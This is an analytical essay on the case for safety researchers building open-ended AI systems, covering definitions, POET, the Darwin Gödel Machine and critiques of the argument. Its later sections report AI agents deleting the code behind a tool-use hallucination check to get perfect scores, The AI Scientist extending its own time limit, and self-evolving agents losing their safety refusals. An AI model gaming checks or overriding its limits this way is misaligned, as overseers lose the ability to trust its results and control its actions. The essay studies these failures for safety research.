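# The case that safety researchers must build open-ended AI systems

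## What is an open-ended AI system, and what does building one involve?

An open-ended AI system is one that keeps producing new things, such as tasks, designs, programs or behaviours, that surprise the people watching it and that they can still learn from. In most machine learning, by contrast, a researcher sets a goal, and an algorithm searches for a good solution and stops when it finds one. Researchers in artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce lifelike processes in software, were the first to take an interest in open-endedness. More recently, machine-learning researchers have pursued it too, some as a route to general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as a human or smarter.

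An open-ended AI system never stops inventing new things. This makes it hard to predict, and so a concern for AI safety, the study of how to keep AI from doing harm. Some researchers argue that safety-minded people should build such systems themselves, because nobody can understand or steer them without being involved in building them. Critics worry that this work brings dangerous capabilities closer.

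Open-ended AI systems are inspired by biological evolution. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes life on Earth as a single run of a single algorithm that has produced new forms for billions of years. By contrast, most programs that imitate evolution by copying, mutating and selecting candidates run for a few days, then settle on a solution or get stuck. This happens partly because they select for a goal. A program that keeps only faster walkers, for example, discards precursors that don't help yet but could have led to better walkers. Researchers call these precursors stepping stones. Stanley and Lehman's novelty search algorithm drops the goal and favours any candidate that behaves differently from earlier ones. Starting from simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, it produced robots that could, and on average they walked better than robots from a program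 that selected for walking.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes open-ended search as an algorithm that keeps generating and selecting varied outcomes without a single fixed goal at which it would stop. It contrasts this with the ordinary method, directed search, in which the designer specifies the desired result. A designer using open-ended search instead specifies conditions that might produce that result, which makes the outcome harder to control. Either method can result in specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the designer's measure while defeating its purpose. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever.

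### Novel and learnable

The most widely used formal definition comes from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a group at Google DeepMind. Under this definition, a system is open-ended for a given observer if and only if it produces a sequence of things, called artifacts, that are novel to that observer and that the observer can learn from.

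The formal version runs as follows. A system produces artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3$ and so on, where an artifact can be anything from a robot's gait to a mathematical proof. After seeing the first $t$ of them, the observer has a model, $\hat{X}_t$, that predicts later ones. When artifact number $T$ arrives, the loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how badly the model from time $t$ predicted it, so a larger loss means a bigger surprise. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over whatever chance is at work in the system. Novelty is then the condition

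$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment $t$ and pick any later artifact $T$: a still later one, $T'$, will be harder to predict. Learnability is the condition

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

An observer who has watched until $t'$ predicts artifact $T$ better than one who stopped at the earlier time $t$. A student reading another laboratory's papers is in this position if the papers keep getting more surprising but reading each one makes the next easier to follow.

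A system must be both novel and learnable to be open-ended. Someone watching steady static on a television soon learns the statistical pattern of the dots, which is all there is to learn, so the static is learnable but no longer novel. If somebody keeps switching the set to a random channel, each with its own arbitrary pattern, every switch brings a surprise. But earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one, so the screen is novel but not learnable.

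Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer and the time span. A stream of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and already familiar to an alien who knows all of aeronautics. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, showed new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off, so Hughes and colleagues consider it open-ended over that month only. They don't consider a language model trained once on a fixed body of text open-ended, because an observer could in principle finish learning what the text contains.

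The safety worry follows almost directly from the novelty condition. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the definition and point out that a safety check may not hold for what the system produces afterwards, since some of it will be less predictable than anything the checker has seen. The learnability condition favors safety, because a system stops being open-ended for people who can no longer follow what it makes. Hughes and colleagues treat people's ability to follow the system's output as a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building.

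Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to this definition because an agent could produce novel and learnable strategies forever without getting better at anything. They instead measure how much information about its environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and call the environment open-ended if some agent can keep increasing that amount at a steady rate. They are right that novelty doesn't guarantee progress, but the older definition remains useful for safety because a system can do harm by surprising people whether or not it is improving.

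### One loop in detail: POET

The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET) is a good system to learn from because it is small enough to follow by eye. Wang, Lehman and colleagues built it at Uber AI Labs and described it in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019). POET invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while training walkers to cross them. It begins with one flat course and one untrained walker, a small neural network, then repeats these steps.

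1. **Train.** Every course has its own walker. The program tries 512 slightly different versions of the walker's network and shifts the network towards the versions that scored well.
2. **Copy and change.** Once a walker scores 200 on its course, usually enough to reach the far end, the program may copy that course and alter it. A gap might widen, a stump might grow, the ground might get rougher.
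3. **Filter.** The program tests a walker on each new course and keeps the course only if the score falls between 50 and 300. A lower score means the course is too hard to learn from yet, and a higher one means it is too easy. The design also gives priority to courses unlike the earlier ones.
4. **Transfer.** The best available walker moves into the new course. At intervals the program also tries walkers from elsewhere on the existing courses, and a newcomer that outscores the resident replaces it.
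5. **Retire.** When the number of courses passes a cap, the oldest goes.

To test whether this indirect procedure helped, Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers on them directly. A course counts as solved at 230 points. On three of the courses, the best of five direct attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because falling loses 100 points and standing still loses none. Since the scores were poor, this is an example of a search getting stuck rather than of specification gaming. POET's own walkers, which had trained on easier courses first, solved the same three courses.

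That is decent evidence for stepping stones, though it comes from a very simple world. POET could vary only the stumps, gaps, steps and roughness of a course, so it could never have produced a door or a swimming pool. Hughes and colleagues expect it to stop producing anything new once its walkers can handle every terrain those settings allow.

### Language models as mutator and judge

POET's builders had to write by hand both the list of features that could change and the rule for deciding which changes to keep. Both are very hard to write for anything more complex than an obstacle course. Foundation models, the large models that learn from enormous amounts of human-made data and underlie today's chatbots, offered a way to avoid writing either by hand.

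A language model can supply variation by making meaningful changes to a computer program, whereas random changes usually break it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this idea to Evolution through Large Models, a system in which a model trained on code made the mutations. Selection is difficult because an open-ended search faces infinitely many tasks that an agent could learn but nobody would care about. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) had a foundation model choose the tasks, reasoning that it had learned something about what people find interesting from what they write. Agents trained on the tasks it chose did better than agents trained on tasks drawn at random, or on tasks chosen only because the agent was making progress at them.

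Some of the work in these systems still happens outside the model. In *CreativeBench* (2026), a model proposes programs, but the surrounding framework runs them and scores them for quality and novelty. Running a program gives a reliable signal of its quality. Many other domains, such as stories and music, have no automatic check as reliable, so a builder must find another way to evaluate the results.

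### An agent that edits itself

The newest systems apply the same idea to AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. They rely on an archive of past solutions, from which an open-ended search picks starting points for new ones. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) describes the general procedure. The archive is a tree that grows from one initial agent and records every agent's scores and parentage. The search picks a parent from the tree, and the parent proposes a change to its own code. The search then applies the change to a copy, tests the copy on a fixed set of tasks, and adds it to the tree. Older agents stay available as parents, so a line that looked unpromising can still produce better agents many generations later.

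The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Its name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. It starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. As new agents are created, the system stores them in an archive and picks parents from it, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring but giving every agent some chance. The chosen parent reads its own test logs, proposes a feature it lacks, and writes that feature into a copy of its code. This child joins the archive only if it runs and can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, rose from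 20% to 50%.

The language model inside this machine never changes while it runs; only the code around it does. The agents also cannot edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the procedure that proposes improvements editable as well, so an agent can change how it changes itself. Its main experiments still kept the model, the tests and the parent-selection rule fixed, and the paper states that it has not yet shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

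The builder of an open-ended system decides what can vary, who or what makes the changes, which results survive, and which parts of itself the system cannot change. These are ordinary engineering decisions, but they shape everything the system later produces. For example, the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that differs from it largely in guiding the search by how promising whole lineages of agents are.

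### Clune's three pillars

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist now at the University of British Columbia, is a co-author of POET, *OMNI*, the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*. The plan that connects them appears in Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*. Most researchers, Clune observed, try to discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and hope that somebody will later fit them together. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, one that itself learns how to produce general AI. It rests on three pillars:

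- learning the architecture of the neural network, meaning the pattern in which its parts connect, instead of designing it by hand;
- learning the learning algorithm, so that the system gets better at picking up new tasks;
- generating the environments in which the system trains, in a useful order.

POET was an early attempt at the last of these, which Clune thought the hardest and least studied. The argument for the whole plan relies on precedent. Computer vision researchers spent years designing feature detectors by hand, but learned detectors began to overtake them around 2012. Evolution has also produced general intelligence once already, though it used an enormous amount of computation, and Clune left open whether anyone could find a shortcut that required little enough computation to be practical. In the same paper, he warned that the approach has dangers of its own.

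### What open-endedness is not

Open-ended algorithms are distinct from AI-generating algorithms, though people often confuse them. Clune notes that an AI-generating algorithm need not be open-ended. For example, if its goal were to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, it would halt when it succeeded. An open-ended algorithm also need not lead to general AI, since it might produce only endless innovations in music.

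The other is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps create a better AI system, which helps create a better one still. POET is open-ended for a while, but it involves no recursive self-improvement because the program that invents the courses never changes. A system could also improve itself recursively without being open-ended, for example by rewriting itself repeatedly to raise its score on one test and stopping once it gets full marks.

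Researchers use the term "open-ended" in different ways. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reserves "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that alter the criteria or machinery of improvement with no fixed outside standard. It contrasts this with bounded self-refinement, where such a standard stays in place. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers it surveys study the bounded kind. By this definition the Darwin Gödel Machine looks bounded, because its benchmark never changes, but its creators call its exploration open-ended, which can also be true. The risks people fear most come from systems that are both open-ended and recursively self-improving, and evidence from a system with only one of those properties may not apply to them.

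### Four ways to work on such a system

A researcher who wants to make these systems safer can take one of several roles. A *builder* designs and runs a system, and decides on its variation, selection and limits. A *tester* probes the behaviour of a finished system, or of an agent it produced, from outside. An *auditor with inside access* can read the system's code, logs and archive but does not design or run it. A *theorist* works out what must be true of a whole class of systems without running any particular one. For example, Zhu and Van Roy prove that an environment with a finite number of actions can never be open-ended in their sense, because identifying the right action takes only a limited amount of information however long the agent explores.

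The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how testers, auditors and builders see different things. A tester could give its best agent new problems and watch for bad behaviour. An auditor could trace that behaviour back through the family tree to the edit that introduced it. But the program discards child agents that can no longer edit code, so an auditor with only the archive would never see them, while the builder could watch them fail and might change the design in response. A tester can also become a builder by downloading the code that Zhang and colleagues published, changing the selection rule and starting a new run. The two sides disagree about whether safety-minded researchers can leave the building to other people and still learn enough by testing, auditing and proving theorems.

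## What exactly is the argument, and who makes it?

The argument that safety-minded researchers should build open-ended AI is spread across four texts, none of which contains all of it. All four are by people who build such systems. Jeff Clune wrote two alone and co-wrote a third, and a group at Google DeepMind wrote the fourth, so the argument has fewer independent advocates than the number of texts suggests.

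### Four texts by builders

The argument starts with Clune's 2019 paper proposing AI-generating algorithms. After urging more researchers to work on them, he explained why this route is more dangerous than the manual one, in which people design an AI piece by piece. If an AI-generating algorithm works, it sets off a runaway process that ends in something smarter than its makers. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first. But he also thought somebody might combine the right ingredients with enough computing power and only find out afterwards what they had made.

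Clune also worried that the builder of an AI produced by such a process would have less control over its values. An AI produced this way would probably also be harder to understand than one that people had designed, although Clune granted that large neural networks may already be so opaque that the difference hardly matters. A researcher who copied the ruthless competition of natural evolution might get a violent or deceptive AI, since violence and deception had helped its ancestors win. An organisation might use competition anyway if it thought it was faster.

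He concluded that the approach needs safety research of its own, and that the people pursuing it should stay in constant contact with safety researchers and ideally "should conduct safety research themselves". He gave three reasons for publishing the idea. The first was that technology usually does more good than harm, though he said this one might be an exception. The second was that society can prepare better for a danger it knows about. The third was that if this is the fastest path to general AI, he found it hard to imagine that society would not take it. He acknowledged that very intelligent people disagreed with his decision to publish.

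The paper described risks more fully than ways to reduce them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed it in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of work in the field, and regretted that it contained no ideas for making the approach safer.

In 2020, Ecoffet, Clune and a colleague listed research problems for open-ended search. They called for "a separate AI safety agenda" because designers set only the conditions of such a search, which makes their job more like regulating an economy than designing a product. A small change in the conditions may have effects that nobody can predict. They did not know whether anyone could control such a search reliably, and they proposed studying the question in low-stakes systems before it became urgent.

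Ecoffet and colleagues also saw a conflict with the usual approach to AI safety, which tries to keep an AI's aims close to what its designers intended. Evolution selected humans for surviving and reproducing, but people also pursue art, justice and friendship, and use birth control. On this view, much of what is good in human life comes from people's freedom to depart from the pressures that shaped them. An open-ended search might produce good agents in the same way. It might equally produce agents that depart from those pressures in terrible ways, so the researchers wanted to know how far a designer can steer the process.

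By 2024, foundation models had made much more general open-ended systems look feasible. Hughes and colleagues argue that solutions to the safety problems "may well depend on the design of the open-ended system", and that researchers must therefore pursue safety and open-endedness "in tandem". They treat safety as part of making the system work. For example, a system free to explore all of mathematics might spend its time on obscure theorems, so its builders need a method for directing it towards useful ones. A good method could also keep it away from dangerous discoveries. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict every failure, so they want systems whose safeguards get stronger as new failures appear.

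In the latest text, a short personal essay titled *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune gives three reasons for doing this work: the benefits outweigh the risks, humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, and open-ended algorithms can make AI safer by finding surprising failures in other models. He wants people who care about safety to work on the technology, but says he respects those who would rather not. He wrote the essay after co-founding a company that works on self-improving AI, so he has a stake in the answer.

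### The argument in five premises

Put together, these texts suggest the following argument.

1. Open-ended AI systems pose dangers that research on the safety of other AI systems does not adequately cover.
2. Researchers can learn some of what they need to know about those dangers only by building such systems.
3. People who build the systems influence the field's norms, meaning the standards and habits that other builders follow.
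4. Somebody will build powerful open-ended systems whether or not safety-minded researchers take part.
5. A safety-minded researcher who takes part adds little to the danger.

Therefore, safety-minded researchers should build open-ended AI systems.

The argument doesn't need all of these to be true. Learning about the dangers is one reason to build and shaping the field's norms is another, so if one fails the other might be enough. Clune's point about finding failures in other models adds a third possible reason, since a tool that finds them is useful even if building it taught its makers nothing an outside tester couldn't have learned. But all of these reasons have to be weighed against the harm that building does, and the argument is much weaker if that harm is large.

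The texts support the five premises very unevenly.

| Premise | Clune, 2019 paper | Ecoffet and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Clune, later essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct dangers | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Knowledge that only building gives | Absent | Absent | Implied | Absent |
| Influence on norms | Absent | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| It will happen anyway | Stated | Implied | Implied | Stated |
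| Little added harm | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied |

Only the claim about distinct dangers appears explicitly in all four, and Shah disputed it early on. In *Alignment Newsletter #115*, he welcomed the 2020 paper but expected the safety work to look much like the work needed for general AI built through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. He thought open-ended search might make the problems harder but would not change what they were. He had already written in the newsletter that Clune's 2019 plan resembled mesa-optimisation, a known worry that a training process will produce a system with goals of its own, except that Clune's plan would produce such a system on purpose.

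Shah was right that much of the list was familiar. Safety researchers were already working on how to see inside neural networks and how to let an agent explore without doing damage. But the argument requires only that solutions developed for ordinary systems, such as one-off safety checks, sometimes fail on open-ended ones, which can happen when an old problem becomes much harder.

The claim that some knowledge comes only from building has much weaker support. Hughes and colleagues come closest to making it when they say safety solutions may depend on a system's design. If they are right, safety researchers need to know the design in detail, but an auditor with access to the code could learn it without having designed the system.

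In 2019, Clune quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's line "What I cannot create, I do not understand" in favour of the manual route to AI, in which people assemble a system piece by piece. People who build an AI this way will probably understand it better than people who write an algorithm that builds it for them. Similarly, a dog breeder can produce a new breed without knowing how a dog's brain works. Building an open-ended system teaches its builder about the process, but perhaps much less about what the process produces.

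A reader's comment below Shah's 2019 review in the Alignment Newsletter explains more clearly what building might teach. The commenter expected these algorithms to improve gradually, so that at some point one would try to deceive people and fail. The builders would notice and have a real example of a deceptive system to study and fix, or a reason to abandon the approach. This is a plausible way to learn, but it depends on early attempts at deception being clumsy. If abilities arrive in a sudden jump, as Clune feared they might, the first system to attempt deception could be good enough to succeed.

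None of the four texts says outright that builders shape the field's norms. Clune implies it in his essay when he hopes that careful people will steer the technology well. Hughes and colleagues hope that raising safety issues early will promote responsibility as the field grows, but people can raise issues in print without building anything.

Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025) summarises a talk in which Hughes gave culture a larger role. He argued that societies already raise intelligent newcomers safely by surrounding children with education, institutions and norms, so open-ended AI that is part of human culture may be safer than tools isolated in laboratories. The comparison is not very reassuring, since children start with human instincts and take many years to become as capable as the adults around them. It also gives builders no special role, since parents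 share the work of bringing up a child with teachers, courts and neighbours.

Clune has become more certain that the technology is coming anyway. In 2019 he argued that society would pursue AI-generating algorithms if they turned out to be the fastest path to general AI. In the essay he calls self-improving AI inevitable. Conitzer (2026) notes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that companies are starting to pursue it, though many of the people involved are asking whether humanity should set it in motion.

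The premise with the least support is that one more builder adds little harm. Clune's essay seems to rely on it, because one person's contribution may look unimportant if the technology is inevitable. But particular people's work can still make an inevitable technology arrive years earlier, which leaves everyone else less time to prepare. The 2019 paper is also hard to reconcile with this premise, because Clune wanted the field to move a substantial share of its research investment into AI-generating algorithms, which would have had little point if extra work made no difference.

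A builder who influences how others approach safety may also do harm. Researchers tend to copy systems that work impressively well, so when a builder's safety habits spread through the field, their methods often spread too, and those methods may make everyone's systems more capable. An obscure builder avoids this problem but influences few people.

### Weak, middle and strong versions

People who agree that safety and building belong together may mean different things. The weak version is that some safety researchers should build open-ended systems. The middle version is that anyone who builds these systems must also work on their safety. The strong version is that only builders can foresee how these systems will fail.

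Clune defends the weak version in his essay. He asks for careful people to join the work and accepts that others will stay out. Joel Lehman, a co-author of the 2020 paper, is an example of a careful person who has done this work. According to Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed him, his interests include AI safety and he co-led OpenAI's open-endedness team.

Clune makes the middle version of the argument in the 2019 paper, where he asks researchers on AI-generating algorithms to do safety research too. Hughes and colleagues also make it, demanding that the two kinds of work go together. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, Clune similarly stressed the importance of thinking about ethics from the start, and hoped that more people would address ethical questions as they saw the technology's potential (Heaven 2021, *Getting AI to create itself*). AI-designed systems might be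 harder to audit for bias, for example.

This is good advice for people who already build open-ended systems, but it gives a safety researcher no particular reason to become one of them. If every builder followed it, there might be less need for safety researchers to join them. Hughes and colleagues describe directing these systems as a good subject for collaboration between safety and open-endedness researchers, which suggests that the two groups can remain separate.

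None of the four texts defends the strong version. Hughes and colleagues come closest, stating that research into open-ended systems "will be essential" to deploying increasingly general AI safely. But testers, auditors and theorists can do such research without building the systems themselves. Ecoffet and colleagues also recommend learning about control from animal breeding and from attempts to intervene in ecosystems, neither of which requires building an AI.

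Some of the evidence from builders counts against the strong version. In Clune's 2019 scenario, the system surprises the person who built it. Rui Wang, who helped develop POET, the program that invents obstacle courses for simulated walkers, liked to leave it running overnight. He told Heaven that when he opened his computer each day, "I don't know what to expect". This was part of the fun, and POET's walkers could hurt nobody, but it shows that people who build a system can't always predict what it will do. Jane Wang, a DeepMind researcher whom Heaven also interviewed, found open-endedness both exciting and scary for this reason. A system meant to do something its makers did not anticipate is harder for them to control.

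Perhaps the best support for the strong version comes from Kenneth Stanley, a co-inventor of novelty search. *Liron Shapira vs Ken Stanley on Doom Debates*, a review of a 2024 interview, quotes him arguing that nobody can foresee which discoveries will lead to which: "Only when you're very close can you do that." He was talking about technology in general, but by the same reasoning, perhaps only people working closely with a system can see its next safety failure coming. Even so, an auditor who reads the logs every day is also close to the system. And if people can foresee only a short way ahead, a builder can't see the distant failures either.

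Stanley did not conclude that safety-minded people should build open-ended systems. He called open-endedness "a different kind of danger" and wanted more people to grapple with it. But the risks of AI were a big reason he was not working on AI at the time, and he had begun to doubt whether his work was something to be proud of. He tentatively suggested reducing the danger by studying how institutions have controlled open-ended processes in the past and by requiring human approval for an AI's big decisions. Someone can therefore know a great deal about building open-ended systems, accept that they have their own dangers, and still decide to stop building them.

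Even if the strong version were true, it would not show that anyone should build these systems. If only builders could foresee the failures, and only by running systems that might fail catastrophically, a government could reasonably forbid everyone to run them. The weak version is easier to defend because it requires only that building teach some safety researchers enough, beyond what they could learn in other ways, to justify the risk it adds.

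### The benefits premise

Clune's essay also contains an argument that doesn't depend on safety research. Clune writes that advanced AI could cure all diseases, end shortages of food and clean water, give everyone an excellent, nearly free education, and let people prosper without destroying the natural world. He expects disruption and real dangers along the way but thinks the good will outweigh the harm.

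If he is right, building could be justified even if every safety premise failed. Builders might learn nothing that outsiders could not, influence no one's standards and speed up a dangerous technology, and the result could still be worth it. This makes the benefits premise powerful, but the premise applies to any capable engineer and gives no special reason to someone whose main concern is safety. Someone who builds for the benefits also need not change their mind because of evidence against the safety case.

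The essay expresses more confidence about this than Clune did in the 2019 paper, where he said that technology generally does more good than harm but warned that general AI could be an exception. He also raised a possible harm that the essay doesn't mention. Evolution caused enormous animal suffering on the way to human intelligence, and an algorithm that imitated it might make simulated creatures suffer, if they can feel. Neither text estimates how likely the good and bad outcomes are, so neither gives a reader who thinks human extinction fairly likely much reason to change that view. In his interview, Stanley weighed the chance to relieve suffering all over the world against the chance of extinction and called both sides "just totally unacceptable".

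Hughes and colleagues suggest a benefit that bears more directly on safety. They think humanity will need open-ended invention to manage superhuman AI, just as societies have had to keep inventing norms and institutions to govern increasingly capable people. People already do a lot of this inventing themselves, so the need for it is a reason to build open-ended AI only if they will be too slow without such AI.

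The benefits premise also fits poorly with Clune's claim that self-improving AI is inevitable. If the technology is coming anyway, so are its cures. One more builder can make them arrive sooner, or make it more likely that they arrive without a catastrophe. Arriving sooner matters a great deal to a child who has leukaemia now, but the same work may bring the dangers forward and leave less time to prepare for them. A safety researcher who accepts that the technology is inevitable therefore can't count all of its benefits as a reason to join, only the difference their own work would make to the timing and the chance of things going well.

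## Does building reveal failures that could not be foreseen from outside?

The designer of an open-ended search has less direct control over its output than the designer of an ordinary program. Ecoffet and colleagues explain why in terms of three things that can differ. The *ideal objective* is what the designer wants, including that nobody gets hurt. The *explicit incentives* are what the program selects for. The *agent incentives* are what the resulting agents come to pursue, if they can learn.

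Their example is evolution. Nobody designed it, but suppose somebody had started it hoping to produce intelligent beings that do good. That hope would be the ideal objective. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with intelligence, let alone doing good. The agent incentives are human desires such as hunger, which kept our ancestors alive when food was scarce. These desires stayed much the same when food became plentiful, and in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

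A search can therefore go wrong in two ways. The explicit incentives may not capture what the designer wanted, which is how specification gaming arises, or the agents may acquire aims that fit those incentives during training but stop fitting them once their surroundings change. Both can also happen in directed search, but a designer who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy directly, so the gap between the goal and the reward is usually narrow. It is harder to choose incentives for a simulated ecosystem that is meant to produce intelligence, because the designer has to guess which pressures might bring it about.

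This is a good reason to expect open-ended systems to fail in surprising ways, but it doesn't show that safety researchers must build them to find out how. One can test that claim by asking, for each known failure, whether anyone had predicted it in print, whether finding it required running the system, and whether an outsider with the code would have found it too.

### Evolved programs that cheated

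The richest collection of such failures comes from researchers who evolve programs. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked these researchers for stories about experiments that had surprised them, received 90 submissions, and published 32 anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored each by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, because a tall body moves fast as it falls. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

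Another story concerns GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. In one experiment, it rewarded candidates for producing output close to the right answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores because one of them had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks when there was nothing to compare the output with.

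Charles Ofria's experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, comes closer to what worries safety researchers. Ofria wanted to prevent the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while and then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving organisms were ones that stopped copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test but copied faster outside it.

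Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but organisms appeared that used their speed-up only some of the time, and some of them passed the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

The experimenters didn't foresee these particular tricks, but economists and social scientists already knew the general rule behind them. A measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to game it, which is known as Goodhart's law or Campbell's law.

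Lehman and colleagues defend the experimenters by citing a well-known result from computer science that nobody can tell what many programs will do without running them. But this result concerns exact outcomes, and people can often predict the sort of thing that will happen without knowing the details. A teacher who sets the same exam every year can't know which pupil will get hold of an old paper, but can be fairly sure that one will. Somebody reading Ofria's code might have worried about the unchanging inputs for the same reason. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know about it, and that warning applies to the exam comparison too. Still, any outsider who ran these programs and looked at the results could have made the same discoveries.

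The stories have two weaknesses as evidence about open-ended systems. First, Lehman and colleagues picked the best ones, so we can't tell from them how often such things happen. Second, of these three cases, only Ofria's organisms evolved without a score to maximise, while Sims's creatures and GenProg's repairs came from directed search with a fixed score.

### Agents that edited their own checks

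The Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and an archive keeps the results, is a more recent test. The system improved on SWE-bench, and its score on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the features the agents added were sensible, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, or making several attempts at a task and picking the best.

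Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by removing them. When the original agent made all the changes, so that better agents couldn't help produce the next ones, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only its latest agent, one bad change made every later improvement harder. The gains also carried over to a language model not used in the run. Running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%.

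Zhang and colleagues then gave the machine a different problem. The model inside it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes imitated tool use when its input grew very long, writing out a command and a report that every test had passed when no command had run. To catch this, the agent's code inserted special markers into the record whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output. An agent scored up to one point per task for avoiding such imitation. Once it managed that, it could score up to one more for using tools in every call to the model, so a perfect average was 2.0.

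Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had become better at detecting false tool use, then tried various ways to remove it. Another agent scored 2.0 after only two changes by deleting the code that inserted the markers, so the check found nothing wrong even though the model could still invent tool use. The agents had been told to leave the markers alone, and they couldn't see the checking code. In runs where they could see it, they cheated this way more often.

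This kind of failure was no surprise. Clune, who helped build the machine, had co-written the 2020 paper that described reward hacking, and the instruction about the markers suggests that the team had considered this trick. By running the machine, they learned that an instruction and a hidden checker were not enough to prevent the trick and that hiding the checker helped somewhat, which nobody could have learned just by thinking about it.

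However, an outsider could have learned this too. Zhang and colleagues published their code, and the deletion is only a few lines long, so anyone who read the winning agent's edits would see it. Repeating the work takes money and about two weeks for a full run on SWE-bench, but it doesn't require having designed the system.

The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI and academic collaborators including Clune presented in 2024, failed in a similar way. It uses language models to propose machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results. When an experiment took too long, the system sometimes edited the code to extend its own time limit instead of making the experiment faster. This was even easier to foresee. A careful reviewer could have objected before anyone ran the program, because the system could change the code that set the limit, and doing so was the quickest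 way to finish.

### Safety that wears away

Agents can also become less safe without cheating. Researchers have found this in self-evolving agents, which carry lessons from one task to the next by updating their memory, tools, working methods or the model itself. Most of these agents are much narrower than an open-ended system, but they keep changing themselves after testing ends, which is one reason open-ended systems are worrying.

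*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety of self-evolving systems built by other teams before and after they evolved. One of them, SE-Agent, draws strategies from past coding tasks and consults them later. After three rounds of ordinary software repairs, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%. Attacks succeeded in 20.6% of cases, up from 0.6%, so many of the requests it no longer refused still did not result in a successful attack.

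The cause can look harmless. In another system, which searches for better ways to organise its own work, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The search had arrived at a process of writing three answers and choosing among them. The selection step tended to pick the more detailed answer, which was often the more dangerous one when the request was for malicious code.

Some of these declines were gradual. When models trained on tasks they had made up themselves, their safety fell over 200 training steps, even though the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Other declines were abrupt. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour was steady until round 60 and then got much worse. A few rounds earlier, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had learned from this that refunds lead to good ratings. Shao and colleagues tested the agent on only ten queries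 every ten rounds, so the exact timing is uncertain, but the example shows why an agent that passes a test may later fail the same test.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, investigated why harmless experience would make agents less safe. They had agents based on seven language models collect notes from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful tasks. All seven became less safe. With GPT-4o, for example, harmful requests on a web-browsing test succeeded 51% of the time, up from 37%.

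To test whether the longer prompt was confusing the model, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The success rate dropped back to 38%, so the cause was the content of the notes. They recorded how to complete tasks but not when to refuse, which made the agents more willing to act. Adding notes about past refusals reduced the damage, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

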